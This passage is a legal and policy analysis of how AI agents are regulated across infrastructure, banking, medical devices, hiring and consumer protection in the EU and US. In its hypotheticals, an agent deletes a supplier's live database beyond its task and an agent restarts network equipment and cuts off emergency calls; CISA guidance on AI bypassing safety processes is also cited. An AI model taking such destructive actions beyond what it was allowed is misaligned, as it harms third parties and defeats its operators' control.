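The second branch of the Act's definition of a safety component includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, and would therefore cover this agent. For infrastructure, though, the draft says a system qualifies "only if" it performs one of the six safety functions, which appears to drop that branch. The Commission can cite recital 55 to support this reading, since it refers to systems used "to directly protect". But the second branch is the more sensible test for agents, because the danger depends on what the agent can switch on or off, and an agent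 that saves money can have the same controls as one that prevents fires.

An ordinary trouble-ticket tool sorts fault reports for engineers, but an agentic version could read a report, restart equipment and undo recent changes to settings on a phone network. One wrong restart might cut off a region's phone service, including emergency calls. The agent would probably remain outside point 2, because the Commission doesn't treat an effect on the availability of services as enough by itself. Recital 55 gives two reasons for regulating infrastructure AI, danger to life and health at large scale and "appreciable disruptions" to social and economic life, but the draft's test focuses almost entirely on physical harm.

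Cybersecurity tools are excluded even when they take action themselves. One of the Commission's examples is a honeypot (a decoy system for attackers) that neutralises threats in real time. Its power grid example is safer, because that tool only alerts security staff and runs independently of the systems that control physical equipment. A security agent that can disconnect a suspicious controller in a substation lacks that separation. Its provider could still argue that its sole purpose is cybersecurity. I expect regulators to resist that argument if a wrong disconnection could damage equipment, but the draft doesn't address it.

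Backups are the Commission's best answer to these cases. The draft lets a builder take into account a grid's protective relays, which disconnect an overloaded line whatever an agent does. But relays mainly protect equipment. When they disconnect a line, its power moves to neighbouring lines, which is how local overloads have sometimes grown into wide blackouts.

Splitting the work between agents doesn't necessarily keep a builder out of the high-risk category either. If a forecasting agent passes its results to a second agent that carries out shutdowns, the Commission's rule on linked agents could make them one high-risk system. The forecasting agent would then be covered because of how the second agent uses its results.

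### The proposal to cover reliability and continuity

The European Commission must review the Annex III list every year. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), appeared in May and drew on 547 responses to a consultation from the previous summer. Around a fifth of respondents wanted to add to Annex III, and several proposed extending point 2 beyond safety components to systems "integral to infrastructure reliability and continuity". That wording would cover the trouble-ticket agent that restarts equipment, and probably the forecasting agent.

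The Commission neither accepted nor rejected the idea, but promised to monitor how intensively operators use such systems and what harm results. Many member states saw no need to amend the annex yet, mostly because the high-risk rules hadn't started to apply, so nobody had experience with them.

As part of the review, the Commission sorted 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. It does not name critical infrastructure among the most common sources of Annex III incidents. This is weak evidence that the risk is small, because the database relies mostly on media coverage, the period ended when companies were still starting to use agents, and infrastructure operators have security reasons not to publicise their failures.

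The Commission could widen point 2 through a delegated act, without a new law, because critical infrastructure is already one of the eight areas. It would have to show that the added systems pose at least as much risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed. An agent that could black out a region might meet this standard, since people depend on electricity for heating and medical equipment, but one whose failures only cause financial loss wouldn't. The next yearly review was due in 2026.

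### Rules that apply whatever the AI Act says

An operator whose agent falls outside point 2 may still have duties under security and resilience laws. Most of these laws don't mention AI, and only some apply to the software vendor.

| Rules | Binding? | Operator | Software vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Yes, through national law | Yes, in listed sectors and usually above a minimum size | Only if it belongs to a listed category itself, such as cloud or managed services |
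| CER Directive (EU) | Yes, through national law | Yes, if designated | No, unless designated itself |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Yes | Not as a user | Yes, if it sells a covered product |
| NERC reliability standards (US) | Yes | Yes, on the bulk power system | No, only through the operator's contracts |
| CISA guidance (US and partners) | No | Advice only | Advice only |

### NIS2, the CER Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act

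NIS2 is the EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services. It covers energy, transport, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure and several other sectors, but usually exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and turnover of up to €10 million. Covered companies must manage the risks to their networks and information systems, including by controlling access, planning for continuity and checking the security of direct suppliers. Senior management must approve and oversee these measures. For companies the directive classes as essential, national law must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

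NIS2's definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of a service, even if there is no attacker. If the trouble-ticket agent takes down a phone network by mistake, the operator may have to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. This covers some of the disruption that point 2 leaves out. But NIS2 has no equivalent of the AI Act's requirements on accuracy or human oversight, so an operator could satisfy it with good access controls and a recovery plan while knowing little about how often the agent makes bad decisions.

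A vendor that only supplies software to the operator has no duties under NIS2 for that sale. If it hosts the agent as a cloud service or remotely administers the operator's systems, it may count as a cloud or managed service provider and have the same kind of duties as its customer. Many agents run as hosted services, so medium-sized and larger builders should check whether they fall into either category. A five-person builder will usually be exempt, and NIS2 will affect it only through the security clauses in its customers' contracts.

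The CER Directive covers resilience more generally, including accidents, natural disasters and sabotage. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. After being notified, each entity has nine months to assess its risks and ten months before its resilience duties begin, so many of these duties will start in 2027. It would make sense for an operator that lets an agent run equipment to include the agent's failure in its risk assessment, but the directive doesn't specifically mention this.

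Designated companies in digital infrastructure are largely exempt from the directive's operational duties because NIS2 already covers them. A cloud company can therefore meet the AI Act's third condition through a designation that itself imposes almost no duties.

One failure can trigger several reports. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives the example of critical entities, which must report disruptive incidents under the CER Directive, and describes how the AI Act limits the overlap. The relief applies to providers that already have equivalent reporting duties, such as an electricity company that built its own high-risk agent. An outside builder without such duties must still meet the two-day deadline for serious disruptions, and may depend on the operator to learn what happened.

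The Cyber Resilience Act is the EU law aimed most directly at vendors. It covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, but mostly not services that run entirely in the cloud. Since September 2026 manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The main requirements, on secure design and updates, start in December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical help for manufacturers, developers and businesses of all sizes. The law should make a grid agent harder to hijack, but a bad forecast or other poor decision by the agent isn't a vulnerability unless someone can exploit it.

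### Mandatory standards for the American power grid

In the United States, the strictest general rules cover the bulk power system, broadly the large power stations and high-voltage transmission lines. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Once approved, the standards bind the system's owners, operators and users, with penalties that can exceed $1 million per violation per day. Local distribution lines are outside the system, so the companies that bring power to homes answer mainly to state regulators for those lines.

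NERC's cybersecurity standards require operators to identify the computer systems whose failure or misuse could, within 15 minutes, affect equipment that the grid needs to run reliably. Operators must then sort these systems by potential impact and apply controls to match. For higher-impact systems, the controls include a secure perimeter, limits on access, and a requirement to approve and record software changes.

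This handles the forecasting agent better than point 2 does. If an agent can control enough power to affect the bulk system within 15 minutes, the operator has to protect the system the agent runs on, whether the agent's purpose is to save money or to prevent damage. An agent that only produces tomorrow's forecast would usually fall outside this duty. The perimeter rules suit equipment on the operator's own premises, so an operator would probably struggle to show compliance for an agent that depends on a model supplier's servers.

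Another standard requires certified human operators to run the transmission system in real time. An agent can advise them, and may be able to carry out some actions under their authority, but it can't simply replace them. None of these requirements tests the agent's judgement. The cybersecurity standards mainly determine who can access and change a system, so an authorised agent may pass every access check and still make a bad decision.

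NERC's standards don't bind software vendors. A supply-chain standard requires operators buying the more important systems to plan for vendor risks, including how vendors will disclose vulnerabilities, report incidents and control remote access. Operators normally pass these requirements on to vendors by contract. If a vendor breaks the contract, the operator can sue or change supplier, but NERC cannot fine the vendor.

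### Voluntary guidance from CISA and its partners

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes guidance that addresses AI much more directly, but nobody has to follow it. CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 with the backing of agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps and switches. CISA warns owners and operators about models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes, two risks that access controls do little to reduce.

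Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the guidance as four principles: understand AI's particular risks, consider carefully where to use it, govern and test it continuously, and build in safety practices such as human oversight and incident plans. For the network operator with the outage agent, this would mean regularly checking that the agent still behaves as it did in testing and keeping a way to run the grid without it.

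In spring 2026, CISA released a second document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The NSA (2026) describes it as a guide to the risks of agents within critical infrastructure, including the defence sector. According to CDO Magazine, it recommends limiting agents' access to critical infrastructure and starting with low-risk tasks. CISA's acting director encouraged developers, vendors and operators to review it, so it has a wider audience than NERC's standards.

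The advice is sound, and it comes closer than any of the binding rules above to addressing what an agent should be allowed to do. It may also gain some indirect force, because operators can write it into contracts and a court might consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. But a regulator can't penalise an operator under the guidance for giving an untested agent full control of its pumps.

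### Sectors without a binding rule

US cybersecurity rules outside the bulk power system are uneven. Since a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration has imposed cybersecurity directives on designated pipeline and rail operators. The directives bind the operators and affect vendors through their contracts with operators. Nuclear plants have their own federal cybersecurity rule. Road-traffic control, district heating, and cloud and data-centre services have no general federal equivalent of NERC's standards, although state rules, government contracts or particular customers' demands may impose some similar requirements.

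The clearest gap is in water. Since 2018 federal law has required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to their electronic systems, and to prepare emergency plans, but it doesn't set security standards for the equipment. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to add cybersecurity to the periodic inspections of water systems, but withdrew the plan within months, after several states and water associations challenged it in court. Snow (2026), writing for WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security information, passed on the advice about agents and stressed limited privileges, monitoring and strong oversight, but small water companies don't have to follow this guidance.

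The EU has fewer gaps between sectors because NIS2 covers most of them, but NIS2's size threshold leaves out some small companies. A small private water company that falls below the threshold, and that its government hasn't designated, could connect an agent to its pumps without duties under NIS2, the CER Directive or, on the Commission's reading, the AI Act's high-risk rules. Drinking-water law would still require the water to be safe. National law and the company's contract with the agent's builder would determine whether anyone had to test the agent first.

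## Sector regulators and laws on decisions about people

A bank that gives an agent access to its payment system already has a supervisor, unlike a small water company that connects an agent to its pumps. Sector regulators mostly work by licensing a firm or approving a product. A national bank in the United States needs a federal charter, which lets examiners look into almost anything it does. The maker of a heart valve must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the valve is safe and effective. These powers apply whatever technology is involved, so both regulators can ask about an agent without an AI law.

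A regulated firm must usually deliver the same outcome whatever tool it uses. An American lender that rejects a consumer's application must normally tell the applicant within 30 days and give specific reasons, either then or when the applicant asks. Congress created this duty in the 1970s with loan officers in mind, but a lender that lets an agent decide must still give accurate reasons, which it can't do if nobody can work out why the agent said no. The duty also covers credit between businesses. If the furniture wholesaler lets an agent decide which shops may buy on credit, a rejected shop can ask in writing for the reasons, although no banking regulator supervises the wholesaler.

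### Bank guidance that leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance that American banks had followed when testing their models. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

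The guidance covers quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It therefore applies to a program that scores loan applicants, but not to an agent that reads the score, emails the applicant for missing payslips and moves the file to the "rejected" folder. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it.

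Regulators still supervise banks' use of agents, even though the guidance leaves agents out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded tools remain subject to the risk management and governance expectations that apply to banks in general. The agencies can back those expectations with a binding order to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", and running an agent without adequate controls could be one.

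The OCC has since partly filled the gap. *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, announced a framework that OCC examiners can use when they look at a bank's AI. An executive order had adopted "super intelligence" as the federal term for AI, so the framework covers ordinary agents as well as superhuman ones. It ties the strength of a bank's controls to what could go wrong. The OCC (2026) gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

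That is a better test for agents than anything in the April guidance, because it is based on what the software can do to the bank's accounts. Before release, a bank might write down what an agent is for, who can start it, which systems it can reach, and when a person has to step in or suspend it. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no enforceable standards and creates no new expectations for banks.

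Banks have reason to take examiners' questions seriously because the same examiners will return the next year. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), citing unnamed sources in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, reported that by October regulators were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems. Smaller banks can expect similar questions. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

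The consequences of a bad answer are less certain than they were. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and FDIC finalised a rule that defines "unsafe or unsound practice" and sets standards for "matters requiring attention", the notices examiners use to make a bank fix a problem. PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026) describes this as a higher bar for both. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to scrap such limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The concern seems fair for agents in particular, because an agent with too many permissions may lose no money for a year and then a great deal in an hour. A higher bar makes it harder for an examiner to insist on changes before the loss.

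### The company that built the bank's agent

Suppose a five-person company sells a bank an agent that answers customers' questions and reverses disputed fees. The builder has no banking licence, but federal law reaches it in two ways.

Under the Bank Service Company Act, when a bank contracts out services the act covers, federal banking agencies can regulate and examine that work "to the same extent" as if the bank did it on its own premises (U.S. Code, *Regulation and examination of bank service companies*). The services include clerical, bookkeeping, accounting and similar functions, which plausibly include reversing fees, so examiners could visit the builder. In practice they have concentrated on large processors that serve many banks, and a small builder will more often get their questions in a form its customer sends.

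The other is an incident rule, issued jointly by the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, that binds the builder directly. A bank must tell its federal regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that it has occurred. A service provider must notify each affected bank as soon as possible if an incident has caused, or is reasonably likely to cause, a material disruption of four hours or more.

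The builder's duty to warn the bank can apply even without an attacker, since the OCC (2021) includes a major computer-system failure among its examples. If the agent corrupts account records and locks customers out for an afternoon, the builder has to warn the bank. SB 53 would require considerably less of anyone in the same situation. But if the agent reverses the wrong fees for a month while every system stays up, the builder may not have to report anything.

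Most other pressure on the builder comes through the bank. In September 2026 the agencies proposed new guidance on banks' suppliers to replace a more detailed 2023 version. It would drop the expectation that banks keep an inventory of every supplier and give more weight to a bank's own "reasonable judgment" about risk. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) emphasises that banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when they perform regulated banking activities, and advises financial technology companies not to expect easier treatment from their bank partners. The guidance wouldn't be binding even once final. On 13 November the agencies gave the public more time to comment, as the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced.

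### Brokers and automated trading

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has no rule written for agents. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes several uses, including agents that analyse market conditions, devise trading strategies and execute the trades, with varying human oversight. FINRA's *GenAI* advises firms to consider how to monitor what an agent can access, where to put a person in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and how to restrict them.

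The binding rules are older and don't mention AI. FINRA requires each member firm to run a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep the firm within securities law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that block orders that exceed preset limits or look like mistakes.

The Knight Capital case shows how these rules apply to software that acts on its own. In August 2012, a faulty update to the firm's order router caused it to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC fined it $12 million the following year, in the first case under the market access rule. The SEC had to show that Knight lacked adequate controls on what the router could send, but didn't have to explain how the router chose its orders. It could make the same case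 against a firm that uses an AI agent to place orders.

This is about as close as financial regulation comes to a binding limit on an agent's actions, but the duty falls on the broker. A company that sells trading agents to brokers but isn't a broker itself is accountable to its customers.

### DORA and technology suppliers in the EU

The EU makes more of its expectations legally binding. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other financial businesses. It covers digital services in general, so it applies to hosted agents as it does to other rented software.

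If a European bank bought the fee agent, it would have to record the contract in a register that supervisors can request. The contract would have to set out what the service does, where the builder processes data, what help the builder gives after an incident and when the bank can terminate. If the agent supported a critical or important function, such as payments, the bank would also need rights to inspect and audit the builder, and a workable exit plan. The bank would also have to check the builder's chain of suppliers, including the company whose model the agent runs on. Whatever the contract says, the bank remains fully responsible for complying with financial law.

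The bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month.

DORA puts direct duties on very few suppliers. European supervisors can designate a technology company as critical to the financial system and oversee it directly. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect these companies and fine them daily if they refuse to cooperate. Their recommendations aren't strictly binding, but a national regulator can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or stop using a company that ignores them. A five-person builder will not be on such a list, so DORA will affect it through the clauses its financial customers must include in their contracts.

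Like most resilience rules, DORA deals mainly with whether systems keep running and data stays intact. A bank could comply with it while using an agent that is always available and easy to replace but gets one fee in ten wrong. Consumer and payments law would have to address those errors.

### When medical software counts as a device

In medicine the main duties fall on the builder. Under American law a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software alone can meet that definition. Intent depends on how the builder presents the product, as with intended purpose in the EU AI Act. A builder that turns a general model into a diagnostic agent is therefore a device maker, while the company that trained the model normally isn't if it never offers it for medical use.

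Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition in 2016, including software for hospital administration and some software that supports clinical decisions. To be excluded, clinical decision software must meet four statutory conditions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recaps these conditions, which in plain terms are as follows.

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
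2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An agent can move across this line when its builder adds a tool. Suppose a company sells hospitals an agent that helps with infections.

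| What the agent does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Books follow-up appointments and prepares bills | Not a device | Administrative software has its own exclusion |
| Suggests an antibiotic to a doctor, and shows the test results and guideline behind the suggestion | Not a device | Meets all four conditions |
| Looks for pneumonia on a chest scan | Device | Analyses a medical image |
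| Tells patients at home which drug to take | Device | Its recommendation doesn't go to a professional |
| Chooses the antibiotic and orders it without a doctor's review | Probably a device | Takes the decision instead of supporting it |

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), revised in January, explains how the agency interprets the conditions. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to cut regulation and promote innovation, and it gives builders some room. For instance, the FDA now says it generally won't enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that many existing policies survived and that there was no fundamental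 deregulatory shift. For example, the training organisation CITI Program says software for patients and caregivers is still "generally device territory".

The guidance offers little that is specific to agent builders. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that it doesn't specifically mention AI, although the commissioner promoted it as an AI measure. This matters most for the fourth condition. A language model can give a fluent explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer, so a doctor may carefully review the stated reasons without seeing the real ones. A builder can reduce the problem by showing the test results and the guideline passage, which the doctor can check without trusting the model. That should be enough for a standard infection, but it is less convincing for an agent that weighs forty items in a patient's history, or for an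 emergency in which the doctor has no time to read the evidence.

Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* confirms that the FDA's guidance, unlike the statute, is not binding. A builder can depart from the FDA's interpretation if it is willing to defend its own.

A builder whose agent is a medical device has to run a quality system, report deaths and serious injuries connected with the product, and, for most products of moderate or high risk, get the FDA's permission before selling. It can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes at the same time, so that updates within the plan don't need a new application. The EU AI Act's approach to planned changes is currently less developed. Unplanned shifts in an agent's behaviour would still be a problem. The hospital has much lighter duties, mainly to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused.

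If the agent isn't a medical device, the FDA has little role. Much of the oversight then comes through the doctor's licence. A state medical board can discipline a doctor who prescribes carelessly, whether or not software suggested the prescription, but the builder has no equivalent licence.

### Colorado's replacement law

Laws on automated decisions apply across sectors, to employers and landlords as well as banks. Colorado passed the broadest such law in the US, SB 24-205, in 2024, but it never took effect. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court, and a magistrate judge froze enforcement while the case went ahead. The legislature then quickly passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026.

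Colorado's replacement AI law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's RAISE Act, but the date could slip. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) treats the date as conditional on the state's attorney general finishing the required rules by then, while Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* describes it only as the attorney general's deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says xAI's lawsuit might also delay the law. A company that has to comply should plan for January.

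Colorado's new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, credit and housing. The law protects job applicants and employees who live in Colorado, and anyone being evaluated for access to an opportunity in the state, according to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers*. It has special disclosure rules for an "adverse outcome", which Skadden explains as a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service, or gives them a materially worse price, pay or other terms.

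Colorado's new AI law gives both builders and deployers duties, but it drops the most demanding requirements of the 2024 act, which were reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists the remaining duties as transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

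This is a large change for the builder of the recruitment package described earlier. The old act would have given it a positive duty to guard against discrimination, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that this duty is gone. Under the new act alone, the builder could keep good records and supply honest documentation without ever testing whether the agent ranks older applicants lower.

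Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the employer, and sometimes to the builder. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant proceed with claims against Workday, which sells hiring software. The applicant argued that Workday was legally an agent of the employers that used its software to screen people out.

### California's privacy rules and Article 22 of the GDPR

California's privacy agency issued rules on automated decisions under the state's consumer privacy act. They cover for-profit businesses above certain sizes, and "consumers" include job applicants and staff. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision must tell people beforehand, let them opt out, and explain on request how it used the technology on them. The opt-out has exceptions, including one for businesses that let people appeal to someone with the authority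 to overturn the decision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

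| | Colorado SB 26-189 | California privacy rules | GDPR Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Consequential decisions in listed areas of life | Lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and pay, healthcare | Any decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person |
| What the software must do | Materially influence the decision | Replace human decision-making, or substantially replace it | Take the decision alone |
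| Who carries the duties | Builder and deployer | Mostly the deployer | Mostly the deployer, as the party that decides why and how to use the data |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | About $8,000 per intentional violation | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The second row is important for agents with an approval step. Suppose the wholesaler's manager approves each rejection the recruitment agent proposes. Colorado's law should still apply, since the ranking influences the result. California's rules, however, don't apply if the manager understands the ranking, looks at other relevant information and has the authority to change the outcome. A manager who approves two hundred rejections in ten minutes doesn't meet that test, so the rules apply. European regulators take a similar view of token review under Article 22.

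Article 22 can also apply to a company that supplies the decision-maker. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores, makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. A builder that sells scores as a service could therefore have duties of its own. A builder that only supplies software for an employer to run usually has the lighter duties of a processor, which handles data on the employer's instructions.

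California's list covers less in practice than it appears to, because the privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. That includes much of what a bank knows about its loan applicants. Federal credit law would still apply to the agent the bank uses on loan applicants, and California's rules would apply to the recruitment agent it uses on job applicants.

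### Agents that damage systems or third parties

All three laws apply only when software makes or helps make a decision about a person. Many of the dangers agents pose don't involve such a decision.

Suppose the wholesaler asks its agent to delete duplicate records. The agent has access to a supplier's ordering system and deletes the supplier's live database. The supplier can't ship anything for a week, other shops lose sales, and several drivers lose a week's pay. They may be worse off than someone refused a small loan, but Colorado's law and California's automated-decision rules don't apply because no software evaluated the drivers for a job, loan or flat. Article 22 doesn't apply either, because deleting a database isn't a decision about any of the people it affects.

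Other parts of the GDPR might apply. If the database held personal data, losing that data by accident can be a data breach, which the supplier may have to report within 72 hours. If the agent had deleted only stock levels and delivery routes, there would be no breach to report, even though the damage to the business could be just as great.

A sector regulator would do better here if it supervised one of the companies. A bank whose agent deleted its own payment records would have to report the incident and answer to examiners. Neither the wholesaler nor its supplier has a sector regulator, so the supplier would mostly have to rely on its contract or sue for damages.

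### What consumer-protection law can reach

General consumer-protection law covers almost every company that sells or uses an agent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, and the states have similar laws. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something important to them. Under the FTC's statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

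Deception law readily covers agent builders because they make claims about their products. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which advertised its "conversational AI" as able to replace human sales staff. The FTC alleged that the company deceived customers about the product's abilities, their likely earnings and refunds, and that some lost as much as $250,000. Many of those customers were small businesses, which the FTC treats as consumers for this purpose. The furniture wholesaler could therefore have the same protection if a builder lied to it about an agent's safeguards.

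Texas had taken a comparable approach to medical software a year earlier, when it settled with Pieces Technologies over the company's claim that its product had an extremely low rate of "severe hallucinations". The product summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about known risks. Texas could settle the case without deciding whether the product was a medical device.

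States can also act against deployers. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle the state attorney general's allegations that it had failed to test its automated underwriting for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants, and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Earnest denied wrongdoing. The settlement requires Earnest alone to test its models and keep written policies on them, which is roughly the kind of duty that Colorado has now removed from its statute.

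After these cases, a builder can lower its risk fairly simply by promising less. A company that advertises no safeguards can't mislead anyone about them, so the FTC would have to rely on unfairness, which is harder to prove. The FTC has also become more reluctant to hold builders responsible for what customers might do. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake product reviews, after concluding that the original complaint didn't show a violation. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates the order.

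California's unfair-competition law treats a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The victim doesn't have to be a consumer. That breadth allows the state to use the law against OpenAI over the alleged attack on Hugging Face, where the main harm was to another company's systems. If the courts accept the argument, California could also use the law against a builder or deployer whose agent broke into someone's network. An agent that deleted a database it had permission to use would be a harder case, because the state would have to find a law that the deletion broke or persuade a court that giving the agent such access was unfair in itself.

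## Contract terms and voluntary disclosure

Even a builder that no regulator supervises has usually accepted a contract with the company that supplies its model. Nearly all the agents catalogued by Staufer and colleagues run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the standard terms of these three companies apply to much of the market. Some of those terms go further than the law, for example by requiring a person to review certain actions before an agent takes them, which many builders have no legal duty to arrange. But each supplier decides how strictly to enforce its terms and when to change them.

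### What the suppliers forbid, and what needs a person

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends input to its models, including builders' customers and people who reach Claude through a cloud provider. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, part of an automated record of changes to such documents. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. A builder that uses Gemini needs to read both Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026).

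OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid fraud, malware and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI also bans real-money gambling and political campaigning. Anthropic bans using its models to make or suggest criminal justice decisions, such as whom to arrest or release early. Google bans using the Gemini API in clinical practice or in products that people under 18 are likely to use.

Google's clinical ban is stricter than American device law. The infection agent described earlier suggests an antibiotic to a doctor and shows its evidence. It probably isn't a medical device under that law, but a builder still couldn't run it on the Gemini API. The builder could run it on Claude if a qualified person reviewed each suggestion, as the doctor would anyway, and the patient was told that AI was involved.

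| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people | A qualified person must review recommendations in 11 areas, including jobs, credit and housing | A person must review high-stakes actions in areas including jobs, credit and housing | A person must supervise automated decisions that materially harm someone's rights in high-risk fields |
| Telling people that AI is involved | Required for those decisions, and whenever a chatbot or agent talks to outside users | No general duty, but no deceit or impersonation | No general duty, but no passing off AI content as purely human work in order to deceive |
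| Medical advice | Allowed with qualified review | Allowed with a licensed professional involved | Banned on the Gemini API |
| Equipment that could hurt someone | Allowed with a person able to stop it and limits that don't depend on the model | Human review if the action is high-stakes | Robotics models not for safety-critical work |

Anthropic's rule on human review of decisions is the most detailed. The reviewer must have relevant training or experience, hold a licence if the law requires one, and have the authority to change the recommendation. Review is unnecessary when the agent only carries out a decision a person has already made. Where the law permits, an agent can also pay an insurance claim in full without review, but a person must review a reduced payment.

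If the recruitment package described earlier runs on Claude, Anthropic's terms require the wholesaler's manager to "meaningfully review" the ranking before acting on it, and applicants must be told that AI helped produce it. These requirements apply now, whereas the EU Act's high-risk duties start in December 2027. Anthropic doesn't define "meaningfully", but a manager who approves two hundred rejections in ten minutes presumably breaks the review requirement.

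OpenAI recently broadened its human-review rule, making it more useful for agents. Its October 2025 policy required human review of high-stakes "decisions", according to ConductAtlas' *Usage policies*. The rule now covers "actions, decisions, transactions, submissions, and other steps" that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to essential services. The trouble-ticket agent that restarts equipment on a phone network is probably outside the EU's high-risk category, but OpenAI's terms arguably require a person to review a restart that could cut off emergency calls.

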